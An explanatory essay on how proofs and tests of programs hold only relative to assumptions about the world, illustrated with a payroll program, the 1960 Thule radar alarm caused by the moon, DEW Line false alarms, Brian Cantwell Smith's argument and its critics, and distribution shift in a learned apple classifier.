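# Correctness relative to a model of the world, and distribution shift in machine learning

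## Proofs, tests and training data: the background

Programs that act in the world depend on descriptions of it, and every such description leaves something out. In the 1980s a group of computer professionals, most of them in the United States, argued that this limits any guarantee of correctness. A mathematical proof or a test can show that a program behaves properly if the description is accurate, but not that the description is accurate. They often cited a false alarm from 1960, when radar echoes from the rising moon produced a warning of a Soviet missile attack. Machine learning has a problem that looks similar. A program that learns its behaviour from examples may do well on more examples of the same sort but badly when the examples change, which researchers call distribution shift. The two problems may be the same, but testing this requires some vocabulary.

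### Programs, specifications and proofs

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. A specification is a formal statement of what the program must achieve, but not how to achieve it. For example, "The output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order" is a specification, and dozens of different sorting programs meet it. A proof of correctness is a mathematical argument that every run of a given program meets a given specification.

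In 1969 the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for such proofs. Hoare wrote P {Q} R; most later authors move the braces and write {P} C {Q}, and the expression now bears the name Hoare triple. C is the program. P, the precondition, is a statement about the values of the program's variables before it starts, and Q, the postcondition, is a statement about them after it finishes. Here is a triple for a three-line program that works out the length of a shift for a payroll:

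```
{ start ≤ end }
elapsed := end − start
hours   := elapsed div 60
minutes := elapsed mod 60
{ 60 × hours + minutes = end − start,  hours ≥ 0,  0 ≤ minutes < 60 }
```

Times are in whole minutes after midnight. The sign := assigns the value on its right to the name on its left, "div" divides and rounds down, and "mod" gives the remainder. The triple means that if the start time is no later than the end time before these three lines run, then afterwards the hours and minutes add up to the time from start to end, the hours are not negative, and the minutes are between 0 and 59.

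The proof works backwards from the postcondition, using Hoare's rule for assignments. For a condition to hold after the line x := f, the same condition with f in place of x must hold before it. Applying the rule to the last line, then the second, then the first, turns the postcondition into a statement about "start" and "end" alone. Most of that statement is true of any whole numbers, because a quotient times 60 plus the remainder always gives back the original number. The exception is the requirement that (end − start) div 60 not be negative, which holds only when start ≤ end, so the proof needs the precondition.

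The three lines do not check the precondition. If a nurse who works from 22:00 to 06:00 enters 1320 and 360, the program returns a shift of −16 hours and 0 minutes. The proof contains no mistake, because it covers only cases in which the precondition holds, and here it does not.

The obvious repair is to add 1440, the number of minutes in a day, to the end time whenever it is smaller than the start time. The program then reports eight hours for the nurse's shift. But the repaired program assumes that the shift lasted less than a day and that the clock ran evenly throughout. On the spring night when the clocks go forward, the nurse works seven hours and the program reports eight. No check on the two inputs could catch this, because they are 1320 and 360, as on any other night.

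An environment assumption is a statement about the surroundings that a proof or test takes as given, such as the one about the clock. A program's model of the world is the simplified description of its surroundings that the program, its specification or its test relies on. The repaired payroll program's model is a world of short shifts and steady clocks. A model–world gap is a difference between the real surroundings and that description that affects what the program does.

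Some of the assumptions concern the computer itself. A machine has a largest whole number, and Hoare set out three things that might happen when a sum exceeds it. On a toy machine whose largest number is 3, adding 1 to 3 might have no result, so that the program never finishes; it might give 3 again; or it might wrap round to 0. A proof that relies on one of these conventions holds only for machines that follow it, and Hoare wanted programmers to list the convention among the "preconditions of successful use". The triple also applies only if the program finishes. Hoare's worked example divides by repeated subtraction and requires only that the numbers not be negative. If the divisor is zero, the program runs for ever, but the triple is still true because it doesn't require the program to finish.

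### Tests

Most programmers, then and now, rely on tests, in which they run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. In Hoare's unflattering description, a programmer tries particular cases, corrects what goes wrong, and after a fairly wide variety of successes believes the program will always work. Hoare estimated that this often took more than half of a project's time. The errors that testing missed could do far greater harm, and Hoare's examples were "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war".

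Unlike proofs, tests run the actual program on an actual machine, so they can reveal problems that a proof would miss, such as a faulty circuit or a wrong belief about overflow. But tests usually can't cover every route through a program. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, counted the routes through a very short program, 1,000 lines long, with a two-way branch every ten lines. Its hundred branches give 2^100 routes, or about 10^30. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years.

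Testers can choose only from the cases they think of. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, pointed out that designers test for just the circumstances they expect may arise, while the unexpected ones do the most damage. Someone who had never thought about night shifts would not have included one in the payroll tests. Testers also can't always treat the cases they tried as a fair sample of the rest. Symons and Horner argue that there is no general assurance that a program's errors follow the kind of random pattern this statistical reasoning needs.

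### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a finished system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether the specification is what the users need. NASA's *Software Assurance Definitions*, which follow an international standard, summarize verification as "you built it right" and validation as "you built the right thing". The software engineer Barry Boehm had expressed much the same distinction in 1984 as two questions, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?", which are quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

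The original payroll program passes verification because it has been proved to meet its specification. It fails validation on its first night in a hospital, but would probably pass in a shop that shuts at six, with the same code, specification and proof. Whether a specification is adequate depends on where the program is meant to be used, and the program's text contains no information about that.

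Hoare thought that once programmers had proved the program, the compiler (which translates it for the machine) and the hardware correct, they could predict results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". This holds only if someone can describe the user's intentions rigorously. Twenty years later the logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, observed that there is usually no way to prove that a mathematical description fits the thing it describes. The evidence for the fit is mostly experience. Barwise did not think this counted against proving programs, since all applied mathematics is in the same position.

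### Why the question became urgent

In 1981 some researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in California found the position less comfortable and started a mailing list about computers and nuclear war. The group took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in 1982, and soon had two developments to worry about. One was launch-on-warning, the policy of firing missiles in retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has gone off. According to Borning, a land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and American radars could detect it about halfway. For the Pershing II missiles that NATO was placing in Western Europe, the Soviet side would have had 12 minutes or less. That leaves little time to consider whether the computer is wrong. The other was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for automatic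 defences that would shoot down missiles in flight, which President Reagan announced in March 1983.

According to Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, some members wanted to argue that such weapons were wrong and others that they would not work. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, favoured the technical case and made it in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which became the group's best-known statement. Finn and DuPont think this choice set the group apart from other anti-nuclear organisations, because it questioned the reliability of the computers more than the ethics of the arms race.

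The technical case also attracted people who did not object to the military. David Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft before resigning from a Strategic Defense Initiative advisory panel in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) gave several reasons why nobody could trust the proposed software. The attacker's weapons and decoys would be unknown until the day of battle, and the software could not be tested realistically before then. Parnas argued that proofs would not make up for the lack of testing, partly because the proved programs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disagreed. In a July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, held in the SAILDART archive, he replied that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs.

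That is a fair answer to the point about length, and better proof techniques could in time make the point obsolete. But no improvement in technique would answer another of Parnas's objections. He argued that there was no specification worth proving a program against, and that even if someone had written one, there would have been no way to prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected.

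### Programs that come from examples

For many tasks nobody can write the specification at all. Suppose a packing shed wants a camera to pick out bruised apples. No one knows how to define a bruise as a condition on the brightness of dots in a photograph, yet any worker in the shed can recognise one. So the shed photographs 5,000 apples in October, and a worker labels each picture "bruised" or "sound". Each picture is a grid of 32 by 32 grey dots, which makes 1,024 numbers, x₁ to x₁₀₂₄. A very simple image classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and answers "bruised" if the total is above zero:

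score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b

A fitting procedure, rather than the programmer, sets the weights. They start at arbitrary values. The procedure goes through the labelled pictures, compares the classifier's answers with the worker's, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the disagreement. After many passes the weights settle. The result is a learned system, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. (Machine-learning researchers usually call it a "model", which is easy to confuse with a model of the world.) Modern systems have billions of weights in a far more elaborate arrangement, but they are fitted in broadly the same way.

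The training set is the set of pictures that the procedure learns from. Classifying these correctly proves little, because a program that memorised them with their labels would make no mistakes on them but be useless on new apples. So before fitting starts, the shed's staff pick 1,000 of the 5,000 pictures at random and set them aside as the held-out test set. If the classifier disagrees with the worker's label on 30 of them, its error rate on the test set is 30/1,000, or 3%.

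What the shed cares about is the error rate on apples in general, and for that it needs the idea of a probability distribution. A distribution assigns a probability to every case that could arise, here to every combination of a picture and a correct label. Sound apples in good light get a large share of the total, and pictures of a worker's thumb get a tiny one. The classifier's true error rate is the probability that its answer is wrong for a case drawn from that distribution:

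true error rate = P( f(X) ≠ Y )

where X is the picture, f(X) the classifier's answer and Y the correct label. The test gives an estimate of this. For 30 mistakes in 1,000 random draws, the usual formula puts the true rate somewhere between 2% and 4%, with 95% confidence.

With 256 shades of grey there are more than 10^2,466 possible pictures, far more than the 2^100 routes through a program, yet a random sample of 1,000 pictures is enough for a decent estimate. That estimate applies only to the distribution the sample came from. It carries over to next month's apples only under the i.i.d. assumption that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

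Suppose the October test had 920 sound apples and 80 bruised ones, and the classifier got 18 of the sound ones (about 2%) and 12 of the bruised ones (15%) wrong, for an overall error rate of 3%. Then a lorry has a rough journey and half its load arrives bruised. If the classifier is exactly as good as before at each sort of apple, its error rate on that load nearly triples to about 8.5%, although its weights are the same and the bruises look the same. New lamps over the conveyor belt could raise the error rate more, because they might also change the rates for sound and bruised apples, and the October test can't show by how much.

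The October pictures come from the training distribution, and the pictures the camera takes at work come from the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two is distribution shift. The 3% figure still holds for October, just as the payroll proof still holds for shifts that end on the day they began. To recognize where these results no longer apply, someone at the hospital has to know about night work and someone at the shed has to notice the lamps. For any proof, test or error rate, we therefore need to ask what it assumes about the world and who checks those assumptions.

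## The radar alarms set off by the moon and by geese

In 1958 the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a network of radar stations to detect Soviet missiles on their way over the Arctic. The network would eventually have sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, and the Air Force wanted it to give at least 15 minutes' notice of an attack. The Greenland station, near Thule, began operating at the end of September 1960. On 5 October the moon rose into the path of its beams, and an attack warning appeared at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs.

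Smith and other critics used this alarm to show that a system can work as specified and still be wrong about the world. It is a good example, but the story has picked up some doubtful details. People also often tell it alongside other false alarms with quite different causes.

### What happened at Thule

Thule had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one aimed 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A climbing missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer could use the two crossings to estimate the missile's path and predict where it would land.

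*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, by the Air Defense Command historian Thomas Ray, gives the fullest account of the alarm. The rising moon set off alarm level five at NORAD, the highest level at the time. The radar's lower fan detected the moon first, and the upper fan detected it 20 minutes later. The computer predicted no points of impact, so the staff treated the alarm as false. The 20-minute gap was also evidence against missiles. At a distance of 3,000 kilometres, the upper fan is about 180 kilometres above the lower one, and a missile climbing at 3 kilometres a second would cover that height in about a minute.

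Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, mention echoes in only one of the fans. They agree with Ray that the computer predicted no impact points, and add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false. Both histories were classified when they were written, so their writers had no need to reassure the public.

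Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Neither official account of the alarm gives a percentage, and the figure may be someone's paraphrase of level five. Wright acknowledges that some sources describe the response as a calm check of the system and others as close to panic.

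In the memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, writes that thousands of warnings reached NORAD's bunker in Cheyenne Mountain, where the doors stayed locked for hours. The detail about the doors can't be right, because NORAD's command centre was then in a building at Ent Air Force Base, and tunnelling into the mountain did not begin until 1961. McManus worked on Thule's tracking radar, which was not under construction until October 1960, so the story is probably second-hand. McManus also writes that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the echoes did not fit the program's criteria for a missile, but that there were so many echoes that they overloaded the computer. This is plausible, and it would explain an alarm at the highest level with no predicted impacts.

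The alarm was also less dangerous than a similar one would have been twenty years later, because bombers made up most of the American retaliatory force in 1960. Wainstein and colleagues point out that the Strategic Air Command could send up bombers on a doubtful warning and call them back, but could not call back missiles.

### How the moon came to look close

A radar finds the distance to an object by timing. It sends out a short pulse of radio waves and measures how long the echo takes to return. The pulse travels there and back at the speed of light, so

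distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Radar signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The Thule radars could detect a missile about 3,000 nautical miles (5,556 kilometres) away, and an echo from that distance returns in about 0.04 seconds. An echo from the moon, roughly 385,000 kilometres away, takes about 2.6 seconds.

The radar sends pulses in a steady stream rather than waiting 2.6 seconds between them, because a missile could travel a long way in that time. If the pulses are all alike, nothing in an echo identifies the pulse that produced it, so the equipment has to calculate distance from the delay as if each echo came from the most recent pulse. This works only if nothing beyond a certain distance returns an echo strong enough for the receiver to detect.

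Suppose that a pulse leaves every 0.04 seconds and that an echo returns from the moon after 2.57 seconds. By then the radar has sent 64 more pulses, the last of them only 0.01 seconds earlier. The equipment therefore measures a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the formula gives a distance of about 1,500 kilometres:

measured delay = true delay mod pulse interval

Here "mod" means the remainder, as in the payroll program. The moon at 385,000 kilometres and a missile at 1,500 kilometres produce the same number.

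The moon's size makes the problem worse, because its edge is about 1,700 kilometres farther away than the nearest point on its surface. The echoes of a single pulse can therefore arrive spread over about 0.012 seconds, and the equipment can register them as many objects strung out over 1,700 kilometres.

Speed was a better clue. At Thule's latitude the Earth's rotation carries an antenna towards a rising moon at only about 0.1 kilometres a second, while a long-range missile travels at several kilometres a second. This difference gives some support to McManus's statement that the echoes did not fit the criteria for a threat.

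### What the designers had left out

Smith wrote that the system's designers had not predicted lunar echoes, and Wright and McManus say much the same. But radar engineers in general knew such echoes were possible. US Army engineers had bounced radar pulses off the moon in January 1946, and staff at a Trinidad prototype of the Thule system reportedly tested lunar reflection in the first half of 1960.

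Engineers had seen the timing error before. In April 1956 a radar in Maine, working in the same frequency band that Thule later used, began to show what looked like storms. They moved unusually fast, had sharp edges and always lay towards magnetic north. Ward and Naka (2000), in *Long-Range UHF Radars for Ground Control of Airborne Interceptors*, explain that these were echoes from the northern lights, which were so far away that their echoes arrived at the same time as echoes of later pulses returning from nearby aircraft. Engineers had not generally expected the northern lights to return echoes at such high frequencies. They traced the cause by comparing the Maine observations with those of a radar in Ottawa and with records of solar flares.

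The missing knowledge was available, but it doesn't seem to have been included in the specification. In November 1957, as Ray summarizes it, the Air Force required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. The summary does not mention the moon. Someone could have tested the system against every item on that list without testing it at moonrise.

If the Trinidad tests took place, it is harder to say that nobody had thought of the moon. But they would not show that anyone had considered how lunar echoes would affect the computer at Thule. Someone could know that the moon reflects radar without realizing that the equipment there would register its echo as a nearby object.

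### The repair

Ray says only that a permanent fix kept lunar echoes out of the computer. McManus describes a device called the Moon Gater, which changed the receiver's frequency every one and a half seconds. Staff switched it on when they expected the moon to rise in one of the station's sectors. In January 1961 NORAD's commander approved similar frequency changes at two-second intervals.

For this to work, the transmitter has to change frequency too. A missile's echo takes at most about 0.04 seconds, so the receiver is nearly always still tuned to the frequency of the pulse that produced it. A lunar echo takes 2.6 seconds, by which time the receiver has changed frequency. If the frequency changed every one and a half seconds, three frequencies in rotation would be enough, because the original one would not return until at least three seconds after the pulse. With only two, the receiver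 would often be back on the original frequency when the lunar echo arrived.

The repair blocked all very distant echoes, so the computer didn't need to recognize the moon. The old assumption about distance then held for the signals that got through. Such a filter is a simple way to detect inputs that a program can't handle.

False alarms continued because passing vehicles and the signal generators that technicians used for maintenance caused electrical interference. The Air Force stopped the interference by fitting suppressors to the vehicles and moving the generators into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then began to set off alarms at Thule and at the Alaskan station, until engineers modified both stations in July 1961.

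The assumption that excluded the moon was wrong from the start, but a designer in 1957 could reasonably have ignored satellites. When the Air Force issued its requirement on 7 November of that year, only two were in orbit, and the second had been launched four days earlier. The assumption that satellites could be ignored became false later, as the United States and the Soviet Union launched more.

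### The geese

The geese story is about an older system, the Distant Early Warning Line, or DEW Line, a chain of 57 stations across the Arctic from Alaska to Baffin Island that was built to detect bombers. Western Electric built it, and the Air Force took it over in August 1957. In the usual story, a flock of geese on its radars was mistaken for a Soviet attack in the 1950s. Versions that give a date, a station and an account of the response are hard to find.

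Ward and Naka include "occasional flocks of birds" among the things that produced false targets on the standard air-defence radars of the early 1950s, along with mountains, buildings and rain. The circuits meant to remove slow-moving objects did not work well enough, so operators had to exclude whole areas of the radar's coverage by hand.

But the DEW Line's designers set both of its main types of radar to ignore anything flying slower than 125 miles an hour so that migrating birds would not trigger them, according to *A History of the DEW Line 1946-1964* (Ray, 1965). Geese usually fly at about 40 or 50 miles an hour. The filter depends on its own environment assumption, that nothing slower than 125 miles an hour deserves an alarm. This assumption was safe for Soviet bombers, but not for every light aircraft.

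A flock may still have caused trouble on an earlier radar, or on the DEW Line when the filter failed. Without a record of the incident, though, the geese are weak evidence that designers overlook things, and the moon is a much better example, because the designers had included birds in their model of the world.

### Nearly ten thousand alarms

The best-documented false alarms on the DEW Line did not involve geese. Its stations had automatic audible and visual alarms so that technicians would not have to watch the screens all day. Before handing the line over, Western Electric ran about a million tests on it and sent aircraft over the stations hundreds of times. From May to September 1958, the Air Force ran its own trial, Project RED SEA, on 13 of the stations.

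It went very well as a test of detection. Twelve American military aircraft made 73 flights across the line, at heights from 2,000 to 45,000 feet, and the main search radars detected every flight. The stations reported 72 of the flights, and 71 of those reports reached the command centres.

The alarms did much worse. The search radar's alarm went off some 9,750 times, and Wainstein and colleagues report that only 14 percent of these alarms were assessed as genuine. That makes about 1,365 genuine alarms and 8,385 false ones, or six false alarms for each genuine one. The false alarms averaged about 67 a day over the 125 days of the trial. "Genuine" here means only that an aircraft was there, and none of the alarms was set off by an attack.

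The suspected causes included clouds, ice floes and electronic interference. Ray does not name birds among them. If the suspicions were right, the designers had dealt with one natural cause of false alarms but not with others that are just as common in the Arctic.

The line's other radar worked like a radio fence. A transmitter at one station sent a continuous beam to a receiver about 50 miles away, and an aircraft crossing the beam changed the signal's frequency. In the trial, this radar missed about a fifth of the 49 known crossings and gave up to four false alarms a minute. Operators lost confidence in it and tended to ignore its warnings. From January 1959 they watched the search radars' screens round the clock, work that automatic alarms were supposed to save. In 1963 the Air Force closed the 28 stations that had only the radio fence.

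A warning system spends nearly all its time with no bomber approaching, so a test made up only of simulated raids gives little information about how often it will be wrong. The detection results from the 73 flights alone would have made the line look close to perfect. The weeks of ordinary Arctic weather showed how it behaved when no bomber came.

### Sorting the alarms by cause

Accounts of the moon alarm often mention three later false alarms. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a large Soviet attack because simulated data from an exercise tape had got into the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment put false missile counts into messages that should have shown none. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled missiles rising from the United States because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected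 from high clouds.

These incidents are evidence of two kinds of failure. The 1979 and 1980 alarms would not have happened if every component had worked and everyone had followed the procedures. The 1960 and 1983 alarms would still have happened, because the equipment was working but had been designed on false assumptions about its surroundings.

| Alarm | Cause | A model–world gap? |
|---|---|---|
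| DEW Line, 1950s | Geese | Yes, if it happened |
| DEW Line trial, 1958 | Clouds, ice floes and interference (suspected) | Mostly |
| Thule, October 1960 | Echoes from the moon | Yes |
| Thule, soon afterwards | Vehicles and signal generators on the site | Partly |
| Thule and Alaska, 1961 | Satellites and their fragments | Yes, but only once there were enough of them |
| NORAD, 1979 | Exercise data in the live system | No |
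| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip | No |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Yes |

In a sense, the 1979 and 1980 alarms also came from false assumptions, since the designers assumed that only real data would enter the live system and that the chips would work. Hoare wanted programmers to state their assumptions about the machine as well. But if every broken part counts as a gap between the model and the world, the term applies to every failure and doesn't help explain any of them. It is more useful to separate assumptions about the system, which its owners can inspect and enforce, from assumptions about the surroundings, which they mostly can't. NORAD had no control over the moon, but it could replace a chip and keep its exercises on separate computers.

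The interference at Thule is a borderline case. The vehicles weren't part of the radar, but they were on the base, so the Air Force could change the surroundings to match the assumption instead of changing the radar.

### What the people knew

None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch, partly because people had information that the warning equipment did not use. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* gives an example from the 1960 alarm, though it is a popular retelling and not a strong source. In its account, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. NORAD's intelligence chief replied that he was in New York, at the United Nations. Slemon decided that the Soviet Union was unlikely to fire missiles at the United States while Khrushchev was there.

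Khrushchev was in New York that day, but neither official account of the alarm includes the conversation. Ray says people disbelieved the alarm because there were no impact predictions. Both reasons could have mattered. The computer that raised the alarm was also the one that would have predicted impacts, whereas the information about Khrushchev's location didn't depend on the radar and so could not have been wrong for the same reason as the alarm. Nobody would want to program a warning system to ignore attacks while an enemy leader is abroad, but Khrushchev's presence in New York gave a person with a few minutes to think a good reason to doubt the alarm.

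In 1983 the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned in a similar way. The satellites had reported only five missiles, and Petrov thought a real American first strike would use far more. He also knew the system was new, and he did not fully trust it.

Such judgement depends on circumstances, though. Wright warns that officers might read the same ambiguous data differently when tension is high. If Khrushchev had been in Moscow during a crisis, his location would not have reassured them. Distrust of the equipment helped Petrov reach the right answer, but on the DEW Line it led operators to disregard alarms, and Ray notes that real aircraft might have got through as a result.

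## Smith's argument that correctness is relative to a model

Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, which an international physicians' organisation held in Budapest in the summer of 1985. He asked whether people could feel safer if programmers proved every program in the new missile systems correct, and he answered no. He mentioned familiar worries such as broken chips, unpredictable operators and the length of the programs, but his main argument would still apply if engineers dealt with all of them.

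### From the model to the proof

Before people write a program, they have to decide how to describe the problem. If the program will control a patient's drug doses, its designers have to describe how fast the body absorbs the drug. They might treat the rate as proportional to weight or to body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. The program and its specification both use that description, so if it includes only weight, neither can distinguish a child from an adult of the same weight.

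Any such description leaves something out. Some traffic lights detect waiting cars by their metal, and Smith noted that bicycles often contain too little to trigger them. He had also seen a light turn green for cross-traffic when a tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the designers had assumed faster vehicles. Smith thought people could not avoid such omissions and should not try to, because anyone who took account of everything would never act. But he added that all abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, a remark that later drew criticism.

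Actions affect whole things, not only the parts that a model represents. When a pump follows the drug program, the drug enters a real patient, including everything about the patient that the designers ignored. Smith thought theorists tended to forget this because they treated computers as pure mathematics, even though people use them to land aircraft and control missiles.

A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification, and both rely on the same model of the world. Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Proofs deal only with the link between the computer and the model. If the designers forgot about the moon, they left it out of both the program and the specification, so the two agree and the proof succeeds.

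Smith claimed that nobody had a theory of the other link, between the model and the world. Logicians and mathematicians had developed most formal techniques to deal with mathematics and physics, and in mathematics relating a model to its subject is hardly a problem because the subject is itself abstract. For other subjects, there was little agreement even on what such a theory would look like.

He therefore wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and say that these proofs show relative consistency, meaning that program and specification agree. But logicians already used that term for a proof that one theory is free of contradictions if another is. The term is also too weak, because two descriptions are consistent if both could be true together, whereas a correctness proof establishes that every run of the program meets the specification. The name did not catch on, but it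 does make clear that the proofs compare two descriptions.

### Wrong wishes and wrong assumptions

Smith described two gaps that a proof leaves open, and it helps to keep them apart. One lies between what people want and what they write in the specification. Suppose someone needs a program that splits a number into two factors, and specifies it like this:

Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

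A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, because 1 × 14 is 14, but the specification did not exclude 1 and the number itself as factors. Adding the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 does not solve the problem, since −1 and −14 meet the new version. The specification fails to express what its writer wanted, but nobody has made a mistake about the world.

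At Thule, the Air Force knew that it wanted a warning of missiles and of nothing else. The problem was a false belief about what else could produce echoes like those from missiles. This is a model–world gap, and stating the Air Force's wishes more clearly would not have closed it.

Smith's refrigerator example illustrates both gaps. He imagined a contract with an outside supplier for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees Centigrade, uses no more than 200 watts, costs less than $100 to make and holds half a cubic metre. A plastic bag that somehow stayed cool would qualify, as would a refrigerator that flung out projectiles whenever someone opened the door, because the buyer has not ruled them out, though they obviously want neither.

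Then Smith imagined a customer who complains that a perfectly good refrigerator doesn't stay cool after putting a working toaster inside it, running it upside down, spinning it at 10,000 revolutions a minute, or unplugging it. The supplier would blame the customer. But the contract doesn't define proper use, and a full definition would need to describe the kitchen, the electricity supply and the customer's habits. People who write contracts rely on common sense to fill in such conditions, but Smith pointed out that programs had no common sense.

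A mistake in what someone asks a program to do is often easier to notice than a wrong assumption about the world, because the program's first results may look wrong to that person. A wrong assumption can go unnoticed until a case arises that violates it. The rest of this discussion concerns wrong assumptions.

### The argument as a formula

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson found a more exact way to separate these things. They worked in requirements engineering, the study of how to find out and write down what a system should achieve. As Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explained, a requirement is a condition on the environment, not on the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. What connects the two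 is a set of statements about how the surroundings behave. In a set of course slides, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the result the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means "entails": if everything on its left is true, then what stands on its right must be true as well. A drastically simplified version for the Thule radar might be:

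- W: Strong echoes that the equipment measures as nearby come only from missiles.
- S: The machine raises an alarm only when it receives strong echoes that it measures as nearby.
- R: The machine raises an alarm only when missiles are coming.

By S, an alarm means there were echoes of that kind, and by W, such echoes mean there are missiles. Together, S and W therefore entail R, which says that an alarm means there are missiles.

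When the moon rises, the machine receives strong echoes, measures them as nearby and raises an alarm, as S requires. There are no missiles, so W and R are both false. But W and S still entail R. Only a case in which W and S are true and R is false would refute the entailment, and moonrise is not such a case because it makes W false. Checking the proof again would therefore reveal no error.

The formula also shows why a successful proof is no evidence for its assumptions. The more the designers assume, the easier R is to prove, so an easy proof may mean that they assumed too much. In the extreme case, their assumptions contradict each other and any requirement follows, because no situation could make the left side true and the right side false.

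The computer itself needs the same treatment. If C describes how the computer behaves and P is the program, programmers have to show that C, P ⊢ S. Putting the two together gives

C, P, W ⊢ R

People can in principle prove all of this, but not that C is true of the actual computer, that W is true of the actual surroundings, or that R is what anyone really wants. Smith's two gaps concern R and W.

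This improves on Smith's diagram because it makes someone write down assumptions about the world that the diagram leaves implicit. Smith thought proofs were useful partly because trying to construct one forces people to set out their model in full, and they often find mistakes in the process. But he saw no reason to believe that a formal specification and proof of the 1960 system would have revealed that its designers had overlooked the moon. That may be too pessimistic. An engineer who had to sign a page stating that only missiles return strong echoes might well have thought of the moon, since radar engineers already knew that it reflected their signals.

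Even so, a written W may not cover the right things. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary that takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Designers have to decide what is relevant before they can describe it, so a designer who thinks the moon is irrelevant will leave it out of W.

John McCarthy had made a similar division several years earlier in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), where he considered a program that tells pilots when to land. He borrowed two terms from the philosophy of language, in which giving a command is an "illocutionary" act and getting someone to carry it out is a "perlocutionary" one. The program's illocutionary specification relates its inputs to its outputs. For instance, it may require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous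 one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors being accurate, the radios working, the pilots obeying and every aircraft using the system.

McCarthy drew a more hopeful conclusion from this than Smith did. He argued that with a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes, people could prove that a program that gives the right instructions will also land the aircraft safely. That is true, but the theory then becomes part of W, and the proof would still depend on whether pilots behave as the theory predicts.

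### Programs that need no model

Peter Ladkin, who studies computer-related aircraft accidents, made the most detailed criticism of Smith. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he argued that Smith had used the word "model" for two different things. One is a facsimile, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel. It is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft in some respects but not others, so people can sensibly ask whether the resemblance is good enough. The other is a description in logic or mathematics. A person who counts five oranges in a bowl describes them without building an imitation of them. On some views in the philosophy of mathematics, the number is a feature of the bowl's contents that the person perceives.

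Ladkin thought that if "model" means any description, the claim that every program depends on a model is true but uninteresting. Smith's argument needs models that are facsimiles or approximations, he said, and some programs use neither. For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is about numbers. Its requirement is mathematical, and people can prove that the program meets it on any computer that works as described. Smith had practically conceded this when he wrote that the model–world relation in mathematics is relatively unproblematic.

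So the claim that all programs depend on a doubtful model is too broad. But this barely weakens Smith's argument, because he was worried about programs that fire missiles. Ladkin agreed that for a missile warning system or a drug dispenser, people may be unable to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend.

Ladkin also objected that a proof is not relative to anything. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is as good in Europe as in the United States. This does not answer Smith, because the proof that W and S entail R is valid everywhere but guarantees R only where W is true.

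### Leaving things out without saying anything false

Ladkin's reply to the remark about violence is stronger. If he says that his jacket is red and doesn't mention its size, buttons or pockets, what he says is still true. An abstract description can leave out most of its subject without misrepresenting any of it, and Smith gave no argument to the contrary.

This is right, so Smith's premise that every model leaves things out isn't enough to show that models go wrong. An omission matters only if the requirement depends on what the designers left out. "Missiles return strong echoes" is true even though it doesn't mention the moon, but it doesn't support R. To prove that alarms occur only when missiles are coming, the designers need the converse, that *only* missiles return such echoes, and this is a statement about everything else in the sky, including things they never considered. Similarly,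 the payroll program's arithmetic left out daylight saving, which did no harm until someone used the result to conclude how long a nurse had worked.

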